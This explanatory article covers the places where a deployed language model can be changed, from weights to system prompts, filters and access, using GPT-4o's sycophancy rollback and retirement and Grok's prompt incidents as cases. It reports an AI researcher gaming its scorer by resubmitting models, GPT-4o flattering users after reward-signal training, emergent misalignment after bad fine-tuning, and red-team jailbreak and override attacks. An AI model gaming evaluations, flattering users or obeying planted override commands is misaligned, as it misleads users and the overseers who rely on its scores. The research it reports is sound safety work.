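# How large language models can be changed after deployment, and how far each change reaches

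## Where a deployed language model can be changed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. A company trains the model on a very large body of writing and then releases it, usually to run inside another product, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool or a bank's help page. Engineers then call the model *deployed*, but its behaviour can still change. The company that trained it may train it further, a business that builds on it may rewrite the instructions that go in with each question, an operator may add a filter that blocks certain answers, and the owner may withdraw the model altogether. These measures act on different parts of the running system, and different people can take them.

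Where a model can be changed matters to anyone who wants it to behave differently but does not own it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (2024) for judges and regulators in that position, who can order a company to act but first need to know what they could order. Conversations with a deployed model do not change the trained model itself, as the psychologist Zhicheng Lin explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A lasting change in its answers must come from a new version of the model, different input text, or different software around it.

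### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank has built a help assistant on a model that another company trained. When a customer types "Can I cancel the transfer I made this morning?", the bank's software puts the bank's instructions in front of the question, such as to be polite and give no investment advice. These hidden instructions are the *system prompt*. The software also adds the earlier conversation and perhaps a page on transfers from the bank's files. All the text that goes into the model for one request is the *context*. The software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

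The model itself consists mainly of *weights*, numbers fixed during training; a large model has billions of them. In each layer, the model uses the weights to combine the numbers that represent the tokens. The intermediate results are called *activations*, and they change with each input. After the last layer, every token in the model's vocabulary has a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses these to pick a token. The software adds that token to the context and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In Lin's outline of such a system, safety filters may then check the text before it reaches the customer or before another program runs it as a command.

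The whole calculation has a compact notation: p(next token | context; weights), the probability of each possible next token given this context and these weights. The context varies from request to request, while the weights stay the same. Writing *c* for the context, *w* for the weights and *z* for the scores, the formula that produces the probabilities, known as the softmax, is

$$p(i \mid c; w) = \frac{e^{z_i(c;\,w)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(c;\,w)}}$$

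where the sum runs over every token *j* in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

If a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, about two in three answers begin with A. If it always takes the most likely token, every answer begins with A. Many systems also divide all scores by an adjustable constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of A to about 0.87 without changing the model.

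Suppose A is the start of an answer the bank does not want. One remedy is to lower A's score from 2 to 0, by changing either the weights or the activations during the run. The exponentials become 1, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so about one answer in five still starts with A. B and C are now more than twice as likely, although their scores are unchanged, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and A has lost most of its share.

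If a filter discards every answer that begins with A, the model still computes the same probabilities: 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C. If the software replaces each discarded answer with a stock apology, about two in three requests end in an apology. If it instead runs the model again until an answer passes, the customer sees B about 73 percent of the time and C about 27 percent.

A change to the weights that lowered A's score until its probability vanished would also yield those last two figures, 73 and 27 percent, so the customer cannot tell the two remedies apart by counting answers. The difference appears when somebody takes the model out of the product, because the new weights go with it and the filter stays behind. Lin similarly argues that when a commercial model's weights are secret, outsiders cannot tell which behaviour comes from the weights and which from the filters.

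### Five places to intervene

The example includes most of the five places where someone can change a deployed model. This count treats filters and the software that decides which model receives a request as one place.

| Place | What changes in the computation | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The function itself: the same context now gives different scores | Until someone replaces the weights again, in every copy that has the new ones |
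| Activations | Intermediate results during a run; the stored weights stay as they are | As long as the software running the model keeps applying the change |
| Context | The input: the same function gives different scores because it starts from different text | One request, or as long as the product keeps inserting the text |
| Filters and routing | Nothing inside the model; other software blocks or replaces text, or sends the request to a different model | As long as the operator keeps that software in place |
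| Access | Whether the computation takes place at all | Until the provider or host restores access |

Changing the weights alters a model most deeply, and the cost depends on how much of the training is redone. Ohm distinguishes pretraining, which builds a general model from scratch, from *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, at an estimated cost of $5 million for computing alone, and the company's chief executive said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten thousand long sentences cost about $8 at early 2024 prices. These models are now old, but the difference in cost explains why companies rarely repeat pretraining to fix something they dislike in a finished model. Cleaning the original training data can also remove more than intended. Ohm recounts that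 when Google prepared a training set by deleting every web page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, it removed a disproportionate share of pages on gay and transgender topics.

Even cheap fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample answers or on people's ratings of its answers, changes the same weights on which the model's knowledge and skills depend. Nobody can therefore simply remove the new behavior. Lin's six misconceptions include the idea that fine-tuning only adds a surface layer to an unchanged model. A change aimed at one kind of question can also affect answers to others. In the three-token example, the bank wanted a lower score for A in one context, but the new weights apply to every context, so someone has to test their effects in the others.

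The person running a model can also change its scores without changing the model itself, by adding numbers to its activations (the intermediate results of its calculation) or capping them. Engineers call this *activation steering*. It requires control of the machine or software that runs the model. The bank sends text to another company's servers and receives text back, so it can't steer activations unless that company lets it.

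Almost anyone can change the context, and the customer does so with every message. The effect can be large. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which GPT-4, with the same weights, did 32.6 to 49.0 percent better when software first looked up relevant documents and put them into the context. When a chatbot greets a returning customer by name, it is usually because the product stored the name in a database and inserted it into the context, without changing the weights.

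What a customer types into the context lasts only for the session and affects no other user. Ohm therefore considers context changes too short-lived to interest most policymakers, but he concedes in a footnote that this reasoning fits system prompts poorly, because the operator inserts the prompt into every conversation and it is close to being part of the program. A sentence in the bank's system prompt can last for years. Its effect still depends on the model, which may follow an instruction in one conversation and not in the next.

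A filter does not depend on how the model behaves. For keeping one person's name out of all answers, Ohm thinks a filter can be more demonstrably foolproof than any kind of training, though a program that looks only for the name will miss nicknames and descriptions. Filters can also block a question before it reaches the model. Only someone who controls the surrounding product can install them. Ohm's chief objection is that filters are as easy to remove as to install, because a model is a file and anyone who copies it gets the model without the filters.

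Routing, like filtering, leaves the models themselves unchanged. Software in front of several models decides which one receives each request, and an operator can change a product's behaviour overnight by sending its requests to a different model. Often the operator doesn't need to do anything, because the model name a product uses may point to a different version from one month to the next.

The bluntest measure is to withdraw access, which the company running the model can do by closing an account or switching the model off. The affected customers can no longer use the model through that company, but its weights don't change, and any copy on a machine outside the company's control keeps running.

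### Models as infrastructure

The bank can rewrite its system prompt, choose which documents go into the context, install filters and switch to another supplier, but it cannot lower A's score in the model itself. The *provider*, the company that trained the model, decides whether customers may fine-tune it, so Ohm calls the companies that pretrain models the gatekeepers of fine-tuning. Customers often reach the model through a third company, a *host*, which runs the provider's model on its own servers. Other customers, such as an insurer, a school and a software firm, may be sending requests to the same weights at the same time.

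Calling a model infrastructure means that many products depend on it and that the people who make those products cannot alter it, just as a bakery depends on the electricity grid but cannot set its voltage. In his chapter of *Governing the Digital Society* (2025), the media scholar Fabian Ferrari compares the arrangement to a tree, with chips and data centres at the bottom, the model as the trunk, and the applications people know at the top. He writes that a change to the trunk can have effects both above and below it. Some product makers can alter the model, however. A customer with permission to fine-tune has some control over the weights, and a developer who downloads a model with *open weights*, published for anyone to run and modify, has as much as the provider.

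An earlier paper by Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch, *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), names three conditions that such systems must meet before a government can govern them. Industrial observability means that outsiders can see how the industry fits together, including which applications rest on which computing infrastructure. Public inspectability means that they can examine the technical substance of the systems, especially the underlying models. Technical modifiability is the extent to which those models can be altered, for instance to add a digital watermark to their output. In the introduction, Ferrari and his colleagues argue that the conditions depend on one another, so a regulator who can observe the industry but can neither inspect nor modify a model gains little. They also treat each condition as a matter of degree.

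Ferrari's later chapter, which builds on the joint article, explains how each layer can be modified. Developers can change the training data, but only before training. Whoever fine-tunes a model can change the fine-tuning examples. Developers choose the architecture, the plan by which the weights connect, and it is hard to change afterwards. Ferrari sees "no reason to modify" the trained weights, because they are the end product of training and altering them by hand would probably damage the model's performance.

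The claim that the weights are off limits is too strong, though it is a sound warning against changing numbers at random. Fine-tuning changes the trained weights, so the row for fine-tuning data and the row declaring the weights off limits describe the same act. Researchers have also developed *knowledge editing*, which calculates a small change to the weights to alter one stored fact. Elsewhere in the chapter, Ferrari lists better safety filters, watermarks and content moderation as technical alterations a regulator might use to curb misinformation, and some of these leave the weights unchanged. "Modifiable" thus covers measures that have little in common beyond their purpose. The three conditions also don't specify where a modification takes effect. A provider may be fully able to change its model while thousands of older copies keep running.

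### What counts as fine-tuning, and what counts as a modification

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) collects 48 techniques for adapting an existing model and reports that the terminology is inconsistent. It describes each technique by six properties: what it changes, what it is for, what data it needs, how long the change lasts, how much of the model's structure it affects, and which type of model it suits. Sorting the techniques into a single list of families would have required arbitrary choices, because one technique can be both a kind of fine-tuning and a way to save money.

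"Fine-tuning" can mean updating all of a model's weights, freezing most layers and updating the rest, or training an *adapter*, a small set of additional numbers that works alongside the original weights. Afdideh and colleagues give these methods different values for structural scope, and the difference affects how easily the change can be undone. Removing a swappable adapter restores the original model. Undoing a full update requires a saved copy of the entire model, which the company may not have kept. A company that reports only that it "fine-tuned the model" therefore hasn't disclosed whether it can reverse the change.

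A change can last in the system around a model even when it doesn't last in the model itself. Afdideh and colleagues classify a user's typed instruction separately from a commercial product's system prompt, because the instruction disappears after the request, while the operator maintains the system prompt and gives it version numbers like other software. Activation steering ends with each run, but a company may store the numbers that steering adds and apply them to every run. The researchers therefore recommend recording separately what has lasted in the model and what has lasted in the system around it. They call a change "permanent" if it stays until someone removes it, so the term includes adapters that an engineer can remove in a moment.

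Afdideh and colleagues leave output filters out of the 48 techniques because a filter changes neither the weights nor the context. They add that the omission reflects the scope of their subject and does not make filters unimportant to regulators. Oddly, the taxonomy therefore includes a new line in a system prompt, however slight its effect, but not a filter that removes two thirds of a product's answers. Ferrari's usage would count the filter as a modification of the system. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a legal test for separating substantial modifications from insubstantial ones.

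Neither word is enough to describe a change to a deployed model. If the bank adds a sentence to its system prompt, it changes the context for its own assistant and no other product, and it needs nobody's permission. If the provider trains new weights, it changes the function behind every answer they produce, but products tied to an older version and copies downloaded earlier still run on the old weights. A description of any measure, whether an engineer, a court or a legislature is behind it, should therefore cover what part of the computation it changes, who can apply it, and which running copies and products it reaches.

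## GPT-4o: retraining, reversing an update and retiring a model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. It finished the next day, and by 27 April the company could tell that something was wrong. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This fault is usually called *sycophancy*, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that pursue human approval, often by flattering or agreeing, instead of giving better answers. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

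OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, as a stopgap. This softened the behaviour quickly but left the new weights running. On Monday, 28 April, the company began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. On 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

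### Which products received the faulty version

Both of OpenAI's accounts discuss only ChatGPT. The company also sells its models through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive the answer. Developers choose the model by name. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in its report on the rollback that one of these names, "chatgpt-4o-latest", pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. Products that used this name therefore very probably received the flattering version and then its predecessor, though neither account confirms this. They probably did not get the stopgap change to ChatGPT's system prompt, since developers who use the API write their own.

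Other names referred to a fixed version. The dated GPT-4o text models listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations* are from May, August and November 2024. All three are older than the faulty update, so a product tied to one of them received neither the fault nor the reversal. If the bank in the earlier example had built its assistant on GPT-4o, whether the assistant started to flatter customers that weekend would have depended on the model name in a single line of its code.

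### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before launch. It ran the model on fixed sets of test questions and had staff experts talk with it. It also ran safety tests, mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause, and gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people respond to them.

The fixed tests looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to these results and launched, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy.

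The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and treat personality faults as a reason to block a launch.

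### How such an update is trained

OpenAI first fine-tunes a pretrained model on sample answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

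OpenAI describes this procedure only in words. In the standard textbook form, training looks for the weights *w* that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid c;\,w)}\left[R(c,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p(\cdot \mid c;\,w)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c;\,w_0)\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average of the combined rating *R* over the answers *y* that the model gives in context *c*. The second is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, whose weights are *w*₀. The divergence, D, is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e raised to the power *R*/β.

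Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The earlier model gives the flattering answer 20 percent of the time. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.4, and β is 0.1. Training on this signal alone reduces the share of flattering answers to about 0.06 percent.

Now the company adds a reward for thumbs-up ratings, which raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. The candid answer still scores higher, at 1.0 to 0.8, and the trained model flatters about 3 percent of the time. Suppose another change in the same update has an equal effect, so that it too yields 3 percent when tested alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.2 to 1.0, and the model flatters 65 percent of the time. The main signal still gives the candid answer 0.6 more than the flattering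 one, but the two additions together give the flattering answer 0.8.

The penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from 20 to 65 percent flattery adds a penalty of about 0.05 but raises the expected reward by 0.09, from 1.04 to 1.13. A β of 1 would have limited flattery to 23 percent, but it would also have weakened the effect of the main signal, which on its own would have reduced flattery only to 12 percent.

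The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It points in particular to the new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. This was an early assessment, and it gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

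### Going back, training further or starting again

Restoring saved weights requires no training, only time to move the servers over, which took about a day for GPT-4o. It removes every fault the update introduced, known or unknown, along with every improvement, but leaves any faults the older version already had. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o only as more balanced, and had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before April.

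Fine-tuning can produce behavior that no earlier version of a model had. The compute it needs depends on the size of the model and the amount of training. In the recent experiments that used the least compute, a training run took half an hour on one chip. The surrounding work is slower, because somebody has to propose a method, run it, and check that the repair holds in new situations without damaging other skills. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each with new training.

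Retraining from scratch costs far more than the other two options, as the figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4 suggests. It is the only one of the three that can leave material out of the original training data or change the model's architecture. It would not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because the reward signals are applied after pretraining, and a new model trained with the same signals could have ended up just as flattering.

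### Whether fine-tuning can repair a chosen fault

Researchers have since shown that further training can reduce sycophancy in other models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced a program that designs and runs safety fine-tuning with little human help. The paper reported lower failure rates on sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training).

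In a larger test in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the repair work to Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and the leaking of private information, and a small model with published weights for each. Five copies of Claude worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The copies could see one another's results, but they were not allowed to use test questions as training data or to let a stronger model write the training examples.

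The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after training has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

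Claude found methods that reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The improvement also appeared on a test Claude had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

Sycophancy was among the hardest faults to repair. In separate runs on sycophancy, Claude's full set-up closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Nearly all the methods it proposed used the same technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

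Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on each. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the people had a single attempt of up to eight hours, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Claude also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported.

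In a further experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, brought the model's combined score for all ten faults to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, reached 72 percent.

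This is good evidence that fine-tuning with little compute can reduce a fault that has already been defined and measured. OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was different because the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and so no score to improve. Even a sycophancy score might have missed part of the problem. Chen and colleagues count a model as sycophantic when it gives up the truth to agree with a user's stated belief, but a model can urge someone to act rashly without doing that. They also did not test whether their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model may well go through in its next update.

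### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depended on both the code and the apparent reason for providing it.

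Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong answers in any field led to broad misalignment, while correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes harmful training data harder to catch by reading through it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini.

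How common the effect is depends on the model and the test. Betley and colleagues' rate of 20 percent came from eight questions they picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point this out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and use a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences. They trained each open-weight model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, twice, with different random settings. They counted only the difference between the two versions, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little.

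GPT-4o showed the effect clearly, with misalignment rising by 13.4 percentage points on the new test and 23.1 points on a test of deception. Only two of the twelve open-weight models showed it both times, and each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, with alignment scores falling after training on insecure code in all four models it covers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

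Schreiber and Goldstein also found that broader misalignment appears late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, had learned 93 percent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, before any broader misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model was meant to learn. OpenAI's customers cannot inspect GPT-4o partway through training, so the researchers instead made each adjustment to its weights much smaller, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

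The damage also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment disappeared from their tests. But good answers to ordinary questions may not be enough to confirm a repair. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved well in standard tests however much insecure code the mixture contained. When the system prompt was about coding, it gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same overall pattern. Tests of a repair should therefore also include situations that resemble the original bad training.

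All these experiments used bad examples on purpose, so they are not evidence that a careful repair will backfire. They do show that a change can spread beyond the subject of its training examples. The three capability checks in Chen and colleagues' study would not have detected a model that still did arithmetic correctly but had started recommending bank robbery.

### Retirement in ChatGPT and in the API

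OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, including some who had grown attached to the model's agreeable style, and the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model again. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered the warmth its admirers had missed.

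That announcement left the API alone. GPT-4o has in fact had several end dates, depending on where people used it and under which name:

| Where GPT-4o was available | End date set by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom versions of ChatGPT on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
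| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

ChatGPT switched users to newer models automatically. Existing conversations and custom versions that users had built on GPT-4o continued on those models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ChatGPT's voice and image features kept running on similar models that OpenAI counts as separate from GPT-4o. API customers have to choose and test a replacement themselves. OpenAI normally gives them at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for the two dated versions at the end of the list.

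Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o lose their versions on the same day that OpenAI retires the base model. They also cannot simply repeat the work on a newer OpenAI model, because the company is closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and remaining active customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so customers have no copy of their own to run once the company retires the model. In some cases, however, developers may be able to keep using a model after its official shutdown by arranging dedicated computing capacity with OpenAI.

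## Grok: changing the instructions and restricting the product

OpenAI used ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap until it could restore the old weights. In May 2025, the system prompt was itself the problem in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly to posts that mention its account on Musk's social network X, and xAI also offers it as a separate service. In later incidents, xAI and X changed the software around the model and restricted a feature.

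### The unauthorised prompt of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X, according to an xAI post reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to IT-Online, xAI said the new text violated company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person who made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

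xAI published its explanation on 16 May. It blamed only the prompt, so nothing suggests that anyone had touched the weights. The company promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was the second such incident, since xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

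xAI did not disclose who made the change. According to Grok's output, its prompt instructed it to accept the genocide story as real and work it into unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that this is poor evidence, because language models often make things up. A model can repeat a prompt that is in its context, but it can also invent a plausible one, and readers can't tell the difference. Soon afterwards, Grok produced answers questioning the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was to blame.

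### How a system prompt affects an answer

A system prompt influences the answer through a step called *attention*. As the model computes the activations for a token, this step mixes in information from the tokens before it, including those of the system prompt. In simplified form, the result for the token at position *t* is

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{r_{ts}}}{\sum_{u \le t} e^{r_{tu}}}$$

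Here *v* is the information that an earlier token contributes, and *r* is a relevance score that the model computes with its weights. The softmax formula from the three-token example turns these scores into shares, *a*. A large model repeats this step in every layer, using several sets of scores in each. If the operator deletes the system prompt, its terms drop out of the sum, and the model processes the next request as if the prompt had never existed.

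The software puts special markers around the operator's system prompt, and fine-tuning rewards answers that follow the text between them. Whether the model follows an instruction depends on how training has shaped its weights to respond to such text, because nothing in the formula guarantees that it will.

Suppose an instruction consists of one token with a relevance score of 2, and ten other tokens in the context each score 0. The instruction gets 42 percent of the attention. If the conversation grows to include a thousand of these other tokens, its share falls to 0.7 percent. If training has instead taught the model to give the instruction a score of 10, it keeps 96 percent among the same thousand tokens. Real models are much more complicated, but their scores also change with a long exchange, a conflicting request or unfamiliar wording. This helps explain why they follow an instruction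 only some of the time.

Like OpenAI's stopgap, the repair in May affected only conversations that would have included the prompt it replaced. Neither the genocide instruction nor its removal would have changed the context for API customers who write their own prompts.

This separation protects API customers from mistakes in the chatbot's prompt, but it also means they don't get its useful instructions. Suppose a model's weights make it prone to some fault, and the provider limits that fault with a sentence in its own chatbot's prompt. The model will still be prone to the fault when customers use it with their own prompts. They can add a similar sentence, but only if they know they need it.

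### Extremist posts in the context, July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that runs before the model in the Grok account on X. Grok then praised Hitler and made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames. In its apology, quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI blamed outdated code in the update. The code was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

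The company froze Grok's account on X on the evening of 8 July, though users could still talk to the chatbot privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. It also deleted antisemitic posts, removed the code and restructured the system around it, all without changing the weights.

Musk gave a different explanation. On 12 July he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to keep Grok from both political extremes. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, the trained model underneath the chatbot. He expected the next foundation model to be much better, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

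Both explanations can be partly right, because an answer depends on both the context and the weights. On xAI's account, the faulty code let extremist posts influence the answers. The weights determined whether the model would imitate such posts or reject them. Removing the code removed that influence, but a model that readily imitates what it reads could fail again when a user pastes in similar material. Musk's post is weak evidence for a fault in the weights, since he described no test and had a new model to promote. But it fits what is known about prompts, which can make an answer less likely without removing the model's ability to produce it.

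### How well models follow a long list of rules

*Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (Madan Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan, 2026) proposes using a much larger system prompt to govern models. The prompt contains 150 rules on matters such as invented citations, overconfidence and private data, and the paper links them to the EU's AI Act and several technical standards. Any operator can give a model the rules without the provider's help, and an auditor can read them. The paper presents them as an addition to safety training, not a replacement for it.

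To test the rules, the researchers had Claude 3 Haiku, a language model, attack other models. It covered 30 kinds of risk with five strategies, such as role play or posing as an authority. In each case it talked with the target model for five turns and then wrote the best attack it had found. The researchers gave the resulting 260 prompts to models from three families, and three other language models judged the answers by majority vote.

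| System prompt | Answers judged risky | Adherence to the 150 rules, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.19% | 8.60 ± 0.12 |
| Short request to be safe, factual and polite | 7.15% | 8.61 ± 0.11 |
| All 150 rules | 4.55% | 8.70 ± 0.09 |

The full set of rules cut the rate of risky answers by about 37 percent, or 2.64 percentage points, which is about seven answers in 260. The short request made almost no difference. The paper gives no margin of error for these rates.

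Models that had never seen the rules scored 8.60 for adherence, and adding all 150 rules raised the score by only 0.10, with overlapping margins of error. The score therefore seems to measure mostly how the models behave without the rules, so it is poor evidence that they obey a prompt.

No person checked the judges' verdicts, and Madan Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that language models may favour text that sounds like the rules. In a few areas, including questions with typing errors, the rules made the results worse. The lead author also devised the rules, so independent replication is more important than usual. For now, the study is weak evidence that detailed instructions work better than a general request to be safe. Even with all 150 rules in place, the judges rated about one in 22 answers to these deliberately hostile prompts as risky.

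### What a published prompt can reveal

When xAI published Grok's prompts, it and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to have done so, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. In them, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". This instruction shows that xAI wanted a sceptical chatbot, but not what Grok will doubt or how often. The same words may also have a different effect after xAI replaces the model's weights.

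Publishing the prompt is still useful because it gives people a better source than Grok's own description of its instructions and lets them see when the wording changes. A researcher with API access can test how the model behaves with the published prompt, and a customer can copy a sentence that limits a fault. The researcher's test only approximates the product on X, which may also add other users' posts to the context or filter the answers.

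If xAI's explanation of the July incident is right, the cause was code that exposed the model to other people's posts, and someone who read only the system prompt would not have found it. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. An employee who bypasses the review of a prompt change might leave the public copy unchanged, unless the company's software produces the public and live versions from the same file.

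One objection to publishing the instructions is that it helps people who want to defeat them. When Madan Mohan and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how their rules were organised and inserted a command to override them, the share of risky answers rose only from 4.55 to 4.83 percent. This result covers one kind of attack, in a study with the weaknesses already described, but it gives little reason to keep the instructions secret. In any case, users have extracted hidden prompts from other chatbots.

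### The image-editing feature, winter 2025–26

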